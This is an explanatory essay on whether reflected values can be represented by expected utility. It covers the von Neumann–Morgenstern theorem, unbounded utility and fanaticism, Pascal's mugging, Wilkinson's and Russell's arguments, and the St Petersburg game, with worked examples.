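# Unbounded and infinite stakes: can reflected values be represented by expected utility?

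## What would it mean for reflected values to be an expected-utility function?

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks options by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version of it in 1738, in a study of gambling, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern foundations in 1944. The theory works well if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Without a limit, some options have no average utility, and principles of choice that each seem hard to deny cannot all be true.

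A person who discovers this about a passing preference can drop the preference, but she can less easily drop values that she has examined closely and still holds.

### Reflected values

A person's reflected values are the values she would endorse if she were fully informed and had reflected carefully. Philosophers have developed the idea mostly in theories of what is good for a person. Peter Railton, for example, held that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed about her circumstances and made no errors in reasoning. Connie Rosati calls this informed self an "Ideal Advisor". On this view, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's work, to ask what is good for a person is to ask what her fully informed self would have her pursue. The same idealisation can apply to things a person values for their own sake, including things that don't benefit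 her, such as the lives of strangers.

In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person starts from the beliefs she already has and revises her general principles and her judgements about particular cases in light of each other until they fit together.

Both approaches have critics. Rosati objects that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and a self transformed by total information might not care about the same things. Different ways of idealising someone might also lead her to different values. The results of decision theory apply whether or not these objections succeed, as long as the values are definite enough to determine which of two options is better.

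One reason to expect reflected values to take the form of a utility function is that reflection is supposed to remove inconsistencies, among other faults. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a short list of consistency conditions on rankings of gambles, and anyone who meets them ranks gambles by expected utility. If careful reflection leads people to meet these conditions, a utility function can represent their values, even if they never think in numbers.

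### Gambles and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In decision theory, an outcome is a complete way things could turn out, with nothing that matters left uncertain. Receiving a thousand ducats is not an outcome in this sense because, as Goodsell (2023) points out in *Unbounded Utility*, the recipient may lose the ducats to a thief, squander them or spend them wisely. A gamble gives various outcomes with various probabilities; many authors say "lottery" or "prospect" instead. A simple gamble has only finitely many possible outcomes, and a sure outcome counts as a gamble that gives that outcome probability 1. Two gambles can also be mixed to make another gamble, such as a 30% chance of playing gamble A and a 70% chance of playing gamble B.

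A person's reflected values rank gambles as better, worse or equally good. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are four conditions on the ranking:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which is better.
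- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in value, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Philosophers dispute most of these conditions, even for considered values. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) casts doubt on Completeness: a thoughtful person might have no view about whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. Most decision theorists therefore ask only that a person could complete her ranking without breaking the other conditions. Continuity seems wrong to people who say that no chance of gaining ten dollars could justify a risk of death, but they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

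The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous counterexample to Independence. In one version, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people choose the sure $2,400 from the first pair but the 33% chance of $2,500 from the second. This combination violates Independence, because the second pair is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 replaced by a 66% chance of nothing in both options.

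Allais concluded that the axiom was at fault. The statistician Leonard Savage thought many people would be alarmed to find this conflict in their preferences and would want to revise them. If Savage was right, reflected values may obey Independence even though everyday preferences often do not. But this is a guess about where reflection leads. Some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, have reflected at length and still reject principles of this kind.

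The theorem itself is not in doubt. A ranking of all simple gambles satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a real number, such that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. For a gamble that gives outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

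Such a function represents the ranking. It is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, so any two functions that represent the same ranking differ only as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used the proof checker Lean 4 to verify that u exists and is unique in this sense.

The core of the proof compares two simple gambles. Let w and b be the worst and best outcomes that either could give. Continuity implies that each outcome x between them is as good as some mixture of b and w; let u(x) be the chance of b in that mixture. Independence implies that putting the mixture in place of x leaves the value of the whole gamble unchanged. Replacing every outcome this way turns each gamble into one between b and w alone. Its total chance of b is p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ), which is the original gamble's expected utility. Independence also implies that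 a higher chance of b is better, so the gamble with the higher expected utility is better.

An expected-utility representation need not describe anything in the person's head, and the mathematics is the same whether or not it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) reports that some philosophers take utility to measure a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others take it to be only a convenient way of representing preferences.

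The proof replaces outcomes one at a time, and it finishes because a simple gamble has only finitely many of them. The theorem does not extend to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. A person could satisfy all four axioms over every gamble, count all outcomes as equally good, and still prefer some gambles that spread their probability over infinitely many outcomes. Ruling this out requires a further principle. The proof also does not require utility to be bounded. If there are infinitely many outcomes, u can rise without limit, and every simple gamble will still have a finite expected utility.

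### How probabilities measure utility

A ranking of outcomes alone does not determine their utilities. Suppose someone ranks four outcomes and labels them 0, 2, 4 and 5, from worst to best. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 average for an even chance of 0 or 5. If she labelled the best outcome 10 instead, the ranking would stay the same, but the second gamble would average 5 and come out ahead.

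Trade-offs involving probability remove this arbitrariness. Suppose outcome A has utility 0 and a better outcome B has utility 1. For any x above 1, an outcome has utility x if a 1/x chance of it, and otherwise A, is as good as B for certain. For example, an outcome has utility 3 if a 1/3 chance of it, and otherwise A, is as good as B. An outcome between A and B has utility 3/4 if it is as good as a 3/4 chance of B and otherwise A. An outcome worse than A has utility −2 if a 1/3 chance of it, and otherwise B, is as good as A for certain.

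Utility in this sense depends on how someone ranks gambles, so it is not an amount of happiness or of anything else that one could measure without asking about risk. Someone may agree that 200 happy lives contain twice as much happiness as 100, and still prefer 100 for certain to an even chance of 200 or none. For that person, 200 lives have less than twice the utility of 100.

Suppose Ruth concludes on reflection that each additional happy life is worth the same as the last. She applies this to risk as well, judging that for any number n, a 1/n chance of n extra happy lives, and otherwise none, is exactly as good as one extra happy life for certain. If no extra lives have utility 0 and one extra happy life has utility 1, then by the definition of utility, n extra happy lives have utility n. If there could be any number of happy lives, Ruth's utilities have no upper limit, and if she weighs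 lives of suffering in the same way, they have no lower limit either.

Utilitarians who rank gambles by expected total welfare agree with Ruth, but a person can have unbounded utilities without being a utilitarian. Goodsell observes that utility might grow only with the square root of the number of happy lives, so that a hundred times as many lives would have ten times the utility. Utility would still exceed any finite limit given enough lives.

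### Unbounded utility and infinite value

Ruth does not regard any outcome as infinitely good. The difference between unbounded utility and infinite value lies in the order of the quantifiers, "for every" and "there is":

- Utility is unbounded if, for every positive probability ε, there is an outcome of finite utility such that an ε chance of it outweighs utility 1 for certain.
- An outcome has infinite value if, for every positive probability ε, an ε chance of that same outcome outweighs utility 1 for certain.

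For Ruth, a one-in-a-million chance of two million extra lives outweighs one extra life for certain. If the chance is one in a billion, she needs more than a billion extra lives. Some number of lives is enough for any chance above zero, but that number grows without limit as the chance shrinks. In Pascal's wager, by contrast, a single outcome, eternal life with God, is supposed to be so good that any chance of it, however slim, outweighs ordinary goods and justifies betting on God's existence.

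The distinction matters because infinite value violates Continuity and unbounded utility does not. If an outcome has infinite value, no mixture of it with an outcome of utility 0 is exactly as good as an outcome of utility 1, as Continuity requires. Any mixture with a positive chance of the infinite outcome is better than utility 1, and the mixture with no chance of it has utility 0, which is worse. So no real number can be the infinite outcome's utility.

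Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, give a more everyday example. A trip to the aquarium is n times as good as a trip to the park, relative to staying home, if a gamble with a 1/n chance of the aquarium and otherwise staying home is as good as the park. The aquarium is infinitely better if the gamble is better than the park for every n. Under the Archimedean axiom, which plays the same role here as Continuity, no gamble is ever infinitely better than another relative to a baseline. Dropping the axiom allows infinite values, but Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, warns against expecting this to resolve the puzzles that come from unbounded finite utilities, because those puzzles have a different source.

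### Dominance and the sure-thing principle

The four axioms describe a gamble only by the probabilities of its outcomes. Some principles of choice also depend on which outcome a gamble gives in which circumstances. Savage therefore treated a gamble as a rule that assigns an outcome to each way the uncertain facts could turn out.

Statewise dominance is the most modest principle of this kind. One gamble is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every case and better in some case of positive probability. For example, by Ruth's values, a gamble that gives five extra lives on heads and three on tails is better than one that gives five on heads and two on tails.

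Savage illustrates a stronger principle, the sure-thing principle, with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and regards the next presidential election as relevant. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he decides to buy. In its ordinary finite form, the principle says that if one gamble is at least as good as another given each answer to a question with finitely many answers, it is at least as good overall, and better if it is better given some answer of positive probability. Savage's official axiom says instead that if two gambles have the same outcomes in some event, those outcomes should not affect which gamble is better. Russell and Isaacs note that the two versions are equivalent given Completeness and some standard background assumptions.

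The sure-thing principle goes further than dominance because it compares the gambles that remain once the question is answered, and these may still be risky. Suppose Ruth must choose between two rescue plans, and there is an even chance of a storm.

| | Storm | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | even chance of saving ten people or none | saves three |
| Plan B | saves four | saves two |

If each life saved counts as one extra happy life, plan A does not dominate plan B, since in a storm plan A may save nobody where plan B would have saved four. But plan A has a higher expected utility than plan B both in a storm (5 against 4) and in calm weather (3 against 2), so the sure-thing principle favours plan A.

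Expected utility agrees, since it is 4 for plan A and 3 for plan B, and it must agree in every such case. The expected utility of a simple gamble is the average of its expected utilities given each answer, weighted by the probabilities of the answers. So if plan A's expected utility is at least as high as plan B's on every answer, its average cannot be lower. Russell points out that Independence amounts to the same idea for gambles described by their probabilities, namely that improving some components of a finite mixture without worsening any improves the mixture.

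### How a representation can fail

Ruth's ranking of simple gambles satisfies all four axioms and can be represented with the number of extra lives as the utility function. But an expected-utility representation of everything she values can still fail in three ways.

An outcome may have no real-number utility. Suppose further reflection convinces Ruth that an eternal life of bliss is worth any risk, however small the chance of getting it. Her values now include an outcome of infinite value, so her preferences violate continuity, and no assignment of real-number utilities will reproduce her ranking.

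A gamble may have no expected utility even though each of its outcomes has a finite utility. In the St Petersburg game with lives as the prize, Ruth gets 2 extra lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each outcome adds 1 to the sum for her expected utility, so the sum has no finite total. Expected utility therefore gives her no real number for comparing this gamble with others.

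It may also be impossible for Ruth to rank the gambles in a way that respects all the principles she wants, even if she doesn't assign them numbers. Goodsell shows that unbounded utility contradicts a set of familiar principles once the sure-thing principle covers questions with infinitely many answers. An additional rule might rank gambles that have no expected utility, but it couldn't remove this contradiction, so Ruth would have to give up one of the principles or change her mind about the value of lives.

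## Do unlimited stakes let tiny chances of vast payoffs decide everything?

If utility is unbounded, then however good a sure thing is, and however small a chance is, some finite prize is so large that the chance of it is better than the sure thing. Philosophers call this view fanaticism, and many people find it hard to accept. It concerns choices between gambles with one or two possible outcomes, all of them finite, so Ruth can't dismiss it the way she might dismiss a contradiction that arises only for questions with infinitely many answers.

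### Why unbounded utility leads to fanaticism

Someone who ranks gambles by expected utility is fanatical exactly when their utilities have no upper limit. If the status quo has utility 0, a gamble that gives a prize y with chance p, and otherwise the status quo, has an expected utility of p × u(y). If utility has no upper limit, then for any good outcome x and any chance p above 0, there is a prize y with u(y) greater than u(x)/p, which makes the gamble better than getting x for certain. If utility can never exceed some limit M, the gamble's expected utility is at most p × M, so once p is below u(x)/M, no prize can make the gamble better than getting x for certain.

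Beckstead and Thomas make essentially this argument in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), though they call fanaticism "recklessness". The proof uses only gambles with at most two outcomes, so Ruth can't avoid the conclusion by refusing to consider the St Petersburg game.

By her values, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of slightly more than 10¹⁰⁹ extra lives is better than a billion extra lives for certain. Risk aversion does not necessarily prevent this kind of preference. If her utility grew only with the square root of the number of lives, she would still prefer the gamble if the prize exceeded 10²⁰⁹ lives. Beckstead and Thomas find the same problem in Lara Buchak's theory, which replaces each probability p with a weight r(p) that can reflect caution. As long as r(p) is above zero whenever p is, a large enough utility outweighs a small r(p).

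The matching view about bad outcomes is that if utility has no lower limit, then for any sure loss and any positive probability, some finite disaster is so bad that accepting the sure loss is better than risking the disaster at that probability.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas show why it is harder than it looks for Ruth to reject fanaticism as absurd and revise her values until they no longer imply it. They imagine a person on her deathbed who receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and after an hour she has made 50,000 trades.

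| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 1/2 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

She dies that night, as she should have expected. Yet every trade looked good when she made it. Each one multiplied her expected years of life by 9.99, and it seems too cautious to turn down ten times as much life to avoid a 0.1% cut in the chance of getting it.

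The general result is that she must take one of three positions. She can accept fanaticism, or she can refuse some trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call "timidity". Or she can deny that betterness is transitive, and say that each ticket is better than the one before although the last is not better than the first.

A theory is timid if, however strict the standard for counting two probabilities as close, there are a payoff x and two close probabilities, p and a slightly lower q, such that no finite payoff with probability q is better than x with probability p. If a theory is not timid, then under some standard of closeness a big enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in its probability. Finitely many slight decreases lead from certainty to any positive probability, so by transitivity some finite payoff with that probability is better than the original sure thing.

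The decreases cannot keep shrinking toward some threshold without ever passing it, because Beckstead and Thomas require that the probabilities close to any given number include all those within some distance on either side of it. Once the sequence is near enough to the threshold, one slight decrease reaches it and another goes below.

This argument doesn't assume expected utility, or even Independence, so someone who gives up the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework still has to choose among the three positions. Bounding utility is the best-known way of being timid, but it has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas doubt in particular that there is a limit to how bad things can be, since further years of misery don't seem to get less bad as they add up.

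### The Lifespan Dilemma and Pascal's mugging

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had described a similar chain of trades, called the Lifespan Dilemma, in 2009. It starts with an 80% chance of an enormously long life and a 20% chance of death within the hour. Each trade lowers the chance of survival by one part in a million and makes the old lifespan roughly the exponent of the new one, a far steeper increase than the devil offers. After about 2.3 billion trades, the chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

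Two years earlier Yudkowsky had published a different puzzle, Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our universe to kill so many people that the number can't be written out in ordinary notation. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising an immense reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always promise more.

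The devil states the probabilities of his trades, but the mugger's victim has to supply her own. Suppose a mugger promises Ruth N extra lives. Her expected gain is N multiplied by the probability that he will deliver, and that probability may fall as N rises. If it falls at least as fast as 1/N, her expected gain never grows. So fanaticism does not by itself commit her to paying. But under fanaticism she cannot dismiss the offer merely because the chance is tiny; she has to hold that it is tiny enough to offset the size of the prize. Yudkowsky worried that this is difficult to defend, because a short phrase can name an enormous number, and a person's doubts about a stranger's claim do not obviously grow as fast as the number does.

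The same arithmetic comes up in arguments about which good causes deserve priority. Bostrom estimated in 2003 how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems. *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023) reports that, on Bostrom's most conservative figure, cutting the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by one in 10²⁴ would do more good than saving a hundred thousand lives directly. Anyone who chose the cut in risk would let a hundred thousand people die, and the cut would almost certainly make no difference.

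### Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism

Most people who accept such conclusions do so because they already accept expected value. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues for them from weaker premises. In his central example, a donor has $2,000. One charity would spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other researches how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Funding this research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives run on positronium computers. Wilkinson concludes that the research is the better option, however small the chance.

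Fanaticism concerns finite prizes, but it also settles the case of infinite ones. If a chance p of some finite number of lives is better than one life for certain, the same chance of infinitely many lives must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas conclude more generally that a fanatic who thinks an infinite good is possible, and better than every finite one, must prefer any chance of it to any finite good for certain. So if Ruth ever counts infinitely many happy lives as a possible outcome, that outcome will have infinite value for her, and no real number can represent its utility.

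Wilkinson assumes that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, and that betterness is transitive. He also assumes stochastic dominance, which says that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. He does not assume completeness. One of his arguments uses a chain of trades like the devil's, and he concedes that someone could reject this argument by refusing one of the trades and consider that a minor drawback.

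He also argues from a premise he calls Scale Independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when the value of every outcome in both is multiplied by the same positive number. He then considers two possibilities for someone who denies fanaticism because she ranks no prize at probability ε above a sure benefit of size v.

- A chance ε of some large prize does beat a smaller sure benefit, say v/10. Multiplying everything by ten gives a chance ε of a prize ten times as large against v for certain. By hypothesis the long shot is now no better, so Scale Independence fails.
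- No prize at probability ε beats any sure benefit, however slight. Now divide the range between ε and 1 into steps as small as you like. Somewhere there must be two neighbouring probabilities such that no prize at the lower one beats any benefit at all at the higher one. An astronomical number of lives would then be no better than a trivial benefit with an imperceptibly higher chance.

Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism. He accepts Scale Independence on the grounds that an extra life adds the same value however many lives there already are. But that claim is about the value of outcomes, and a person can accept it without being equally willing to take risks at every scale. Anyone with bounded utilities will reject Scale Independence, so the argument may not persuade them.

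His last arguments are about things the choice can't affect. In population ethics, the "Egyptology objection" is that whether to have a child today should not depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson extends this to gambles with Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two gambles never changes which is better. Many bounded utility functions violate it. Some unbounded ones do too, which means a fanatic's choices can also depend on facts about ancient Egypt. With square-root utility, for example, one life for certain is better than an even chance of three lives or none, but if a hundred other people exist whatever happens, the gamble is better.

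Background Independence leads to the argument Wilkinson considers strongest. Suppose Omar rejects fanaticism and would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Omar is also very unsure how much good and bad there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which he cannot change. If his uncertainty is spread widely enough, saving one life barely raises the probability that the world's total value reaches any given level, and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number of lives raises it more. Wilkinson shows that this happens when the uncertainty follows a wide enough Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. In Omar's case, a width of about a million lives is enough. Once the background uncertainty is included, the long shot stochastically dominates the sure life, so Omar must take the long shot.

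Suppose Omar could spend years on archaeology and learn exactly how much value the Indus Valley contained. By Background Independence, he would then judge the long shot no better than the sure life, whatever he found. He already knows this, yet he must rank the long shot higher until he does the research. Wilkinson calls this inconsistency deeply irrational. Citing work by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, he adds that our actual uncertainty about distant planets may be wide enough to require the same ranking for chances as small as one in a billion. If so, people who reject fanaticism will still have to take many of the long shots they hoped to avoid.

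The remaining case against fanaticism is mostly the feeling that it can't be right. Wilkinson distrusts this feeling because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that anti-fanatical convictions are more than first impressions and grow stronger the more we reflect. If he is right about Ruth, careful reflection would lead her away from unbounded utilities. But philosophers who have reflected on the matter for years disagree, so it's hard to predict what she would conclude.

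### Strong principles that turn against fanaticism

Russell examines two of these arguments. One, from Beckstead and Thomas, uses a principle Russell calls Separability: one gamble is better than another exactly when it is still better after both are combined with the same background gamble. The numbers below are chosen to match the devil's first trade, with lives in place of years.

| | Probability 0.999 | Probability 0.001 |
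|---|---|---|
| Option X, here | 9 lives | none |
| Option Y, here | none | 1 life |
| A distant galaxy | 1 life | none |
| X plus the galaxy | 10 lives | none |
| Y plus the galaxy | 1 life | 1 life |

Option X is clearly better than option Y, since it gives a much higher chance of many more lives. Separability implies that it is still better with the galaxy included. So a 0.999 chance of ten lives is better than one life for certain, which is the trade the devil offered. Similar tables support each later trade, so by transitivity the gamble reached after the last trade is also better than one life for certain.

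Russell accepts that Separability is very plausible but shows that it can't be true in general if all that matters is the number of happy lives. He adapts a proof by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. Let W be the St Petersburg game with lives as the prize. Let X and Y each give one life fewer than W at each probability, giving 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, and so on. W stochastically dominates both. By Separability, getting W's result here and again in a distant galaxy is better than getting X here and Y there. An extra coin toss can link the gambles. On heads, X gives 1 life and Y gives twice W's result minus one; on tails, they swap. X and Y still have the right probabilities, but together they always give exactly twice W's result. So getting W's result twice would be better than a combination that always gives the same number of lives as that.

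Fanatics can retreat to a version of Separability restricted to simple gambles, which is consistent with stochastic dominance and is enough for the argument from distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas anticipated something like this, saying that modest violations of Separability might be acceptable and that their complaint was about dramatic ones. Russell replies that the reason for believing the restricted principle is that distant events we can't affect are irrelevant, and that this reason supports the unrestricted principle equally well. Since the unrestricted principle fails, the reason deserves less trust.

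We can also keep full Separability by denying that enough good in one place can always make up for a loss in another. Russell describes a model in which the value of what happens nearby and the value of what happens far away each have an upper limit, and the total value is their sum. Fanaticism is false in this model. More generally, he proves that Separability and stochastic dominance, with modest further assumptions, rule out fanaticism.

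Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument has the same problem, because fanatics face the kind of inconsistency that Wilkinson holds against Omar. Omar's inconsistency seems irrational because of a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection, which says that if one gamble is not better than another given any answer to some question, it is not better overall. Russell proves that Negative Reflection and stochastic dominance together contradict fanaticism. A fanatic can construct a game like St Petersburg that is better than every one of its possible results. If she compares two independent games of this kind, the second with slightly better prizes, the second is better by stochastic dominance. But once she learns the second game's result, the prize she has won is worse than the first game, which is still unplayed. She therefore knows in advance that she will regret choosing the better game.

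If the principle covers only questions with finitely many answers, it becomes the ordinary sure-thing principle, which fanatics can accept. Russell gives a new argument for fanaticism by showing that the sure-thing principle and Background Independence, with a few assumptions about which outcomes can be compared and traded off, imply fanaticism about either good outcomes or bad ones.

In one of his examples, n happy lives have utility −2⁻ⁿ, which rises from −1 towards 0 without reaching it. Adding a fixed number of lives to every outcome multiplies all expected utilities by the same positive number, so Background Independence holds, and tiny chances of huge happy populations are never worth much. But if an unhappy life counts as −1 happy lives and the function is extended to negative n, as Background Independence requires, utility falls without limit. Ten unhappy lives have utility −1,024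 and a hundred have about −10³⁰, so ten unhappy lives for certain would be better than a 1 in 10²⁷ risk of a hundred.

So the broad principles count against fanaticism, although their narrower versions support it. Russell finds neither original argument persuasive and declines to say whether fanaticism is true. Ruth can consistently go on ranking simple gambles by expected total welfare, but she can no longer claim that her view, unlike its rivals, follows from simple principles that hold without exception.

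### Possible people

Another argument for Ruth's view starts from individuals. If two options offer every person the same prospects, it seems that neither can be better overall. Goodsell studies a cautious form of this idea, Anteriority, on which two gambles are equally good overall if each possible person is equally likely to exist in both and, given that she exists, has the same chance of reaching each level of welfare. Anteriority is weaker than the related "ex ante Pareto" principles, on which an option that gives everyone better prospects is better overall, and many non-utilitarians could accept it.

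It fails if there are infinitely many possible people. Suppose there are two infinite lists of them, the Jovians and the Saturnians, who would all be equally happy, and compare four gambles.

1. Two Jovians will exist with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. The numbers have the same probabilities, but a separate coin decides whether the people are Jovians or Saturnians.
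3. The separate coin decides whether nobody exists or both groups do, each at its full size.
4. Nobody exists with probability 1/2, four Jovians with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on.

The first two gambles are equally good, because it doesn't matter which equally happy people exist. Each possible person has the same chance of existing in the second gamble as in the third, so by Anteriority those two are equally good. The third and fourth give the same numbers of happy people with the same probabilities, so they are equally good too. But the first is better than the fourth, because the two differ only in that the first has a 1/2 chance of two happy people where the fourth has a 1/2 chance of nobody.

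Goodsell concludes that Anteriority should be rejected because stochastic dominance is more fundamental. His proof doesn't assume an infinite population or unbounded value, but it does require a gamble with no limit on how many people might exist. He also points out that the example weakens the original Egyptology objection. If a representative of Saturn has already tied the Saturnians' existence to one result of the coin, it matters which result someone on Jupiter ties the Jovians' existence to, even though neither choice affects the other planet. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and Goodsell's other assumptions must therefore accept that remote facts sometimes matter.

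This undermines any argument for fanaticism that relies on Anteriority in full, and it makes appeals to the irrelevance of distant events less convincing. It doesn't undermine fanaticism itself, since Ruth's ranking of simple gambles never needed Anteriority. Goodsell shows that a version limited to gambles in which only finitely many people might exist is consistent with his other premises. Even that version is a problem for someone who adds up welfare and puts no limit on how well one life can go. Suppose Ann and Bob each face a 1/2 chance of welfare 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. If they always get the same result, their total is 4 with probability 1/2, 8 with probability 1/4, and so on. Their results can instead be linked, without changing either person's chances, so that one of them always gets 2 while the other gets at least 4. The total is then 6 with probability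 1/2, 10 with probability 1/4, and so on, which is better.

### Between fanaticism and its opposite

One can reject fanaticism without holding that one must always turn down extreme long shots. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that this stronger view is untenable. He starts by observing that real choices seldom set a sure thing against a tiny chance. A voter's candidate, for example, already has some middling chance of winning, and her vote raises it very slightly. Someone who objects to fanaticism should presumably also hold that some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however good that outcome is.

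Suppose the sure improvement is an extra year of life and the small probability is 1 in 1,000. One of 1,000 cards will be drawn at random to decide how long someone lives, and every card starts at 1,001 years. A trade adds a year to every card and then takes 1,001 years off one of them. The consistent anti-fanatic accepts, because she gains a year for certain and the loss affects only one card in a thousand. She accepts the same trade for each of the other cards in turn. After 1,000 trades every card has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001, so she is certain to live 1,000 years. But she prefers the 1,001 years she started with, so her preferences are circular. Tarsney's proof requires only that preferences should not be circular, that a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one, and that any outcome could be improved. Bounded utilities avoid the circle, but only because they sometimes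 favour a tiny shift in probability over the sure improvement.

Tarsney recommends a position in between: a person may have no preference between a sure good and a long shot at a vast one, without regarding them as equally good. Reflection might well leave Ruth in that state. But an expected-utility function ranks every pair of simple gambles, so if her reflected values left some pairs unranked, no single function could represent them.

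## What happens to expected utility in the St Petersburg and Pasadena games?

The St Petersburg game is the oldest of several gambles that have no expected utility Ruth could compare with anything else. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 if that takes one toss, and the prize doubles with each additional toss.

### The Bernoullis' problem

The Basel mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713 in a letter to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. In his version a player rolls a die until a six comes up, and wins 1 coin if that takes one roll, 2 if it takes two, 4 if it takes three, and so on. Montmort saw no difficulty in it, but Nicolaus had found one when he tried a shortcut for calculating the game's value, x. If the first roll isn't a six, the player faces the same game again with every prize doubled, so x = (1 + 5 × 2x)/6. The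 only solution is x = −1/4, which can't be right for a game that never costs the player anything. In the letters, which Richard Pulskamp translated as *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), Nicolaus concludes that the calculated value must be infinite, but that anyone who paid an infinite sum to play would be sure to lose.

The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728 and suggested that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel reached the same idea independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the game takes its name from the St Petersburg journal in which Daniel published his solution in 1738. He took the utility of wealth to be its logarithm, so each extra ducat matters less the more a person has. In *New Theory on the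 Measurement of Risk*, he calculated that the game, with a first prize of one ducat, is worth exactly two ducats to someone who owns nothing and about six to someone who owns a thousand. Nicolaus called the theory ingenious but replied that it did not solve his problem, because he had asked what price would be fair between two players, not how much pleasure the winnings would bring.

### Prizes stated in utility

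Daniel's solution works only because the prizes are sums of money that double. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. Suppose a player's utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth. If the game leaves her with about 7 ducats when heads comes on the first toss, 55 on the second, 2,981 on the third and 8.9 million on the fourth, her utilities again double, from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. Someone whose utility grows with the square root of the number of happy lives would need prizes of 4, 16, 64 and 256 lives for the same doubling. As long as utility has no upper limit, there is a prize for each toss that is good enough to continue the doubling.

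Decision theorists therefore state the prizes in utility from the start, which means that any diminishing value of money or lives is already included. Each possible result then adds 1 to the expected utility:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, and Nicolaus's shortcut also fails here. The player has an even chance of winning 2 or of facing the same game with doubled prizes, so the game's value v would have to satisfy v = 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2v = 1 + v, which no real number does.

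We can assess the St Petersburg game without adding up infinitely many terms. Suppose the game stops after n tosses and pays nothing if heads has not come up by then. This shortened game has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of exactly n. The full game pays the same if heads comes up within n tosses and more if it doesn't, so it is better by statewise dominance. This holds for every n, so the full game is better than getting any finite utility for certain. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conclude from this that it is worth paying any finite amount to play.

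If the prizes are lives, Ruth must prefer the game to a million extra lives for certain, even though she has only a 1 in 524,288 chance of getting more than a million from it and a 3/4 chance of getting four or fewer.

### Why infinity cannot be the game's utility

Assigning the St Petersburg game an expected utility of ∞ ranks it above every finite outcome and satisfies the equation v = 1 + v. But this value can't reflect improvements to the game, because adding 1 to ∞ leaves it unchanged.

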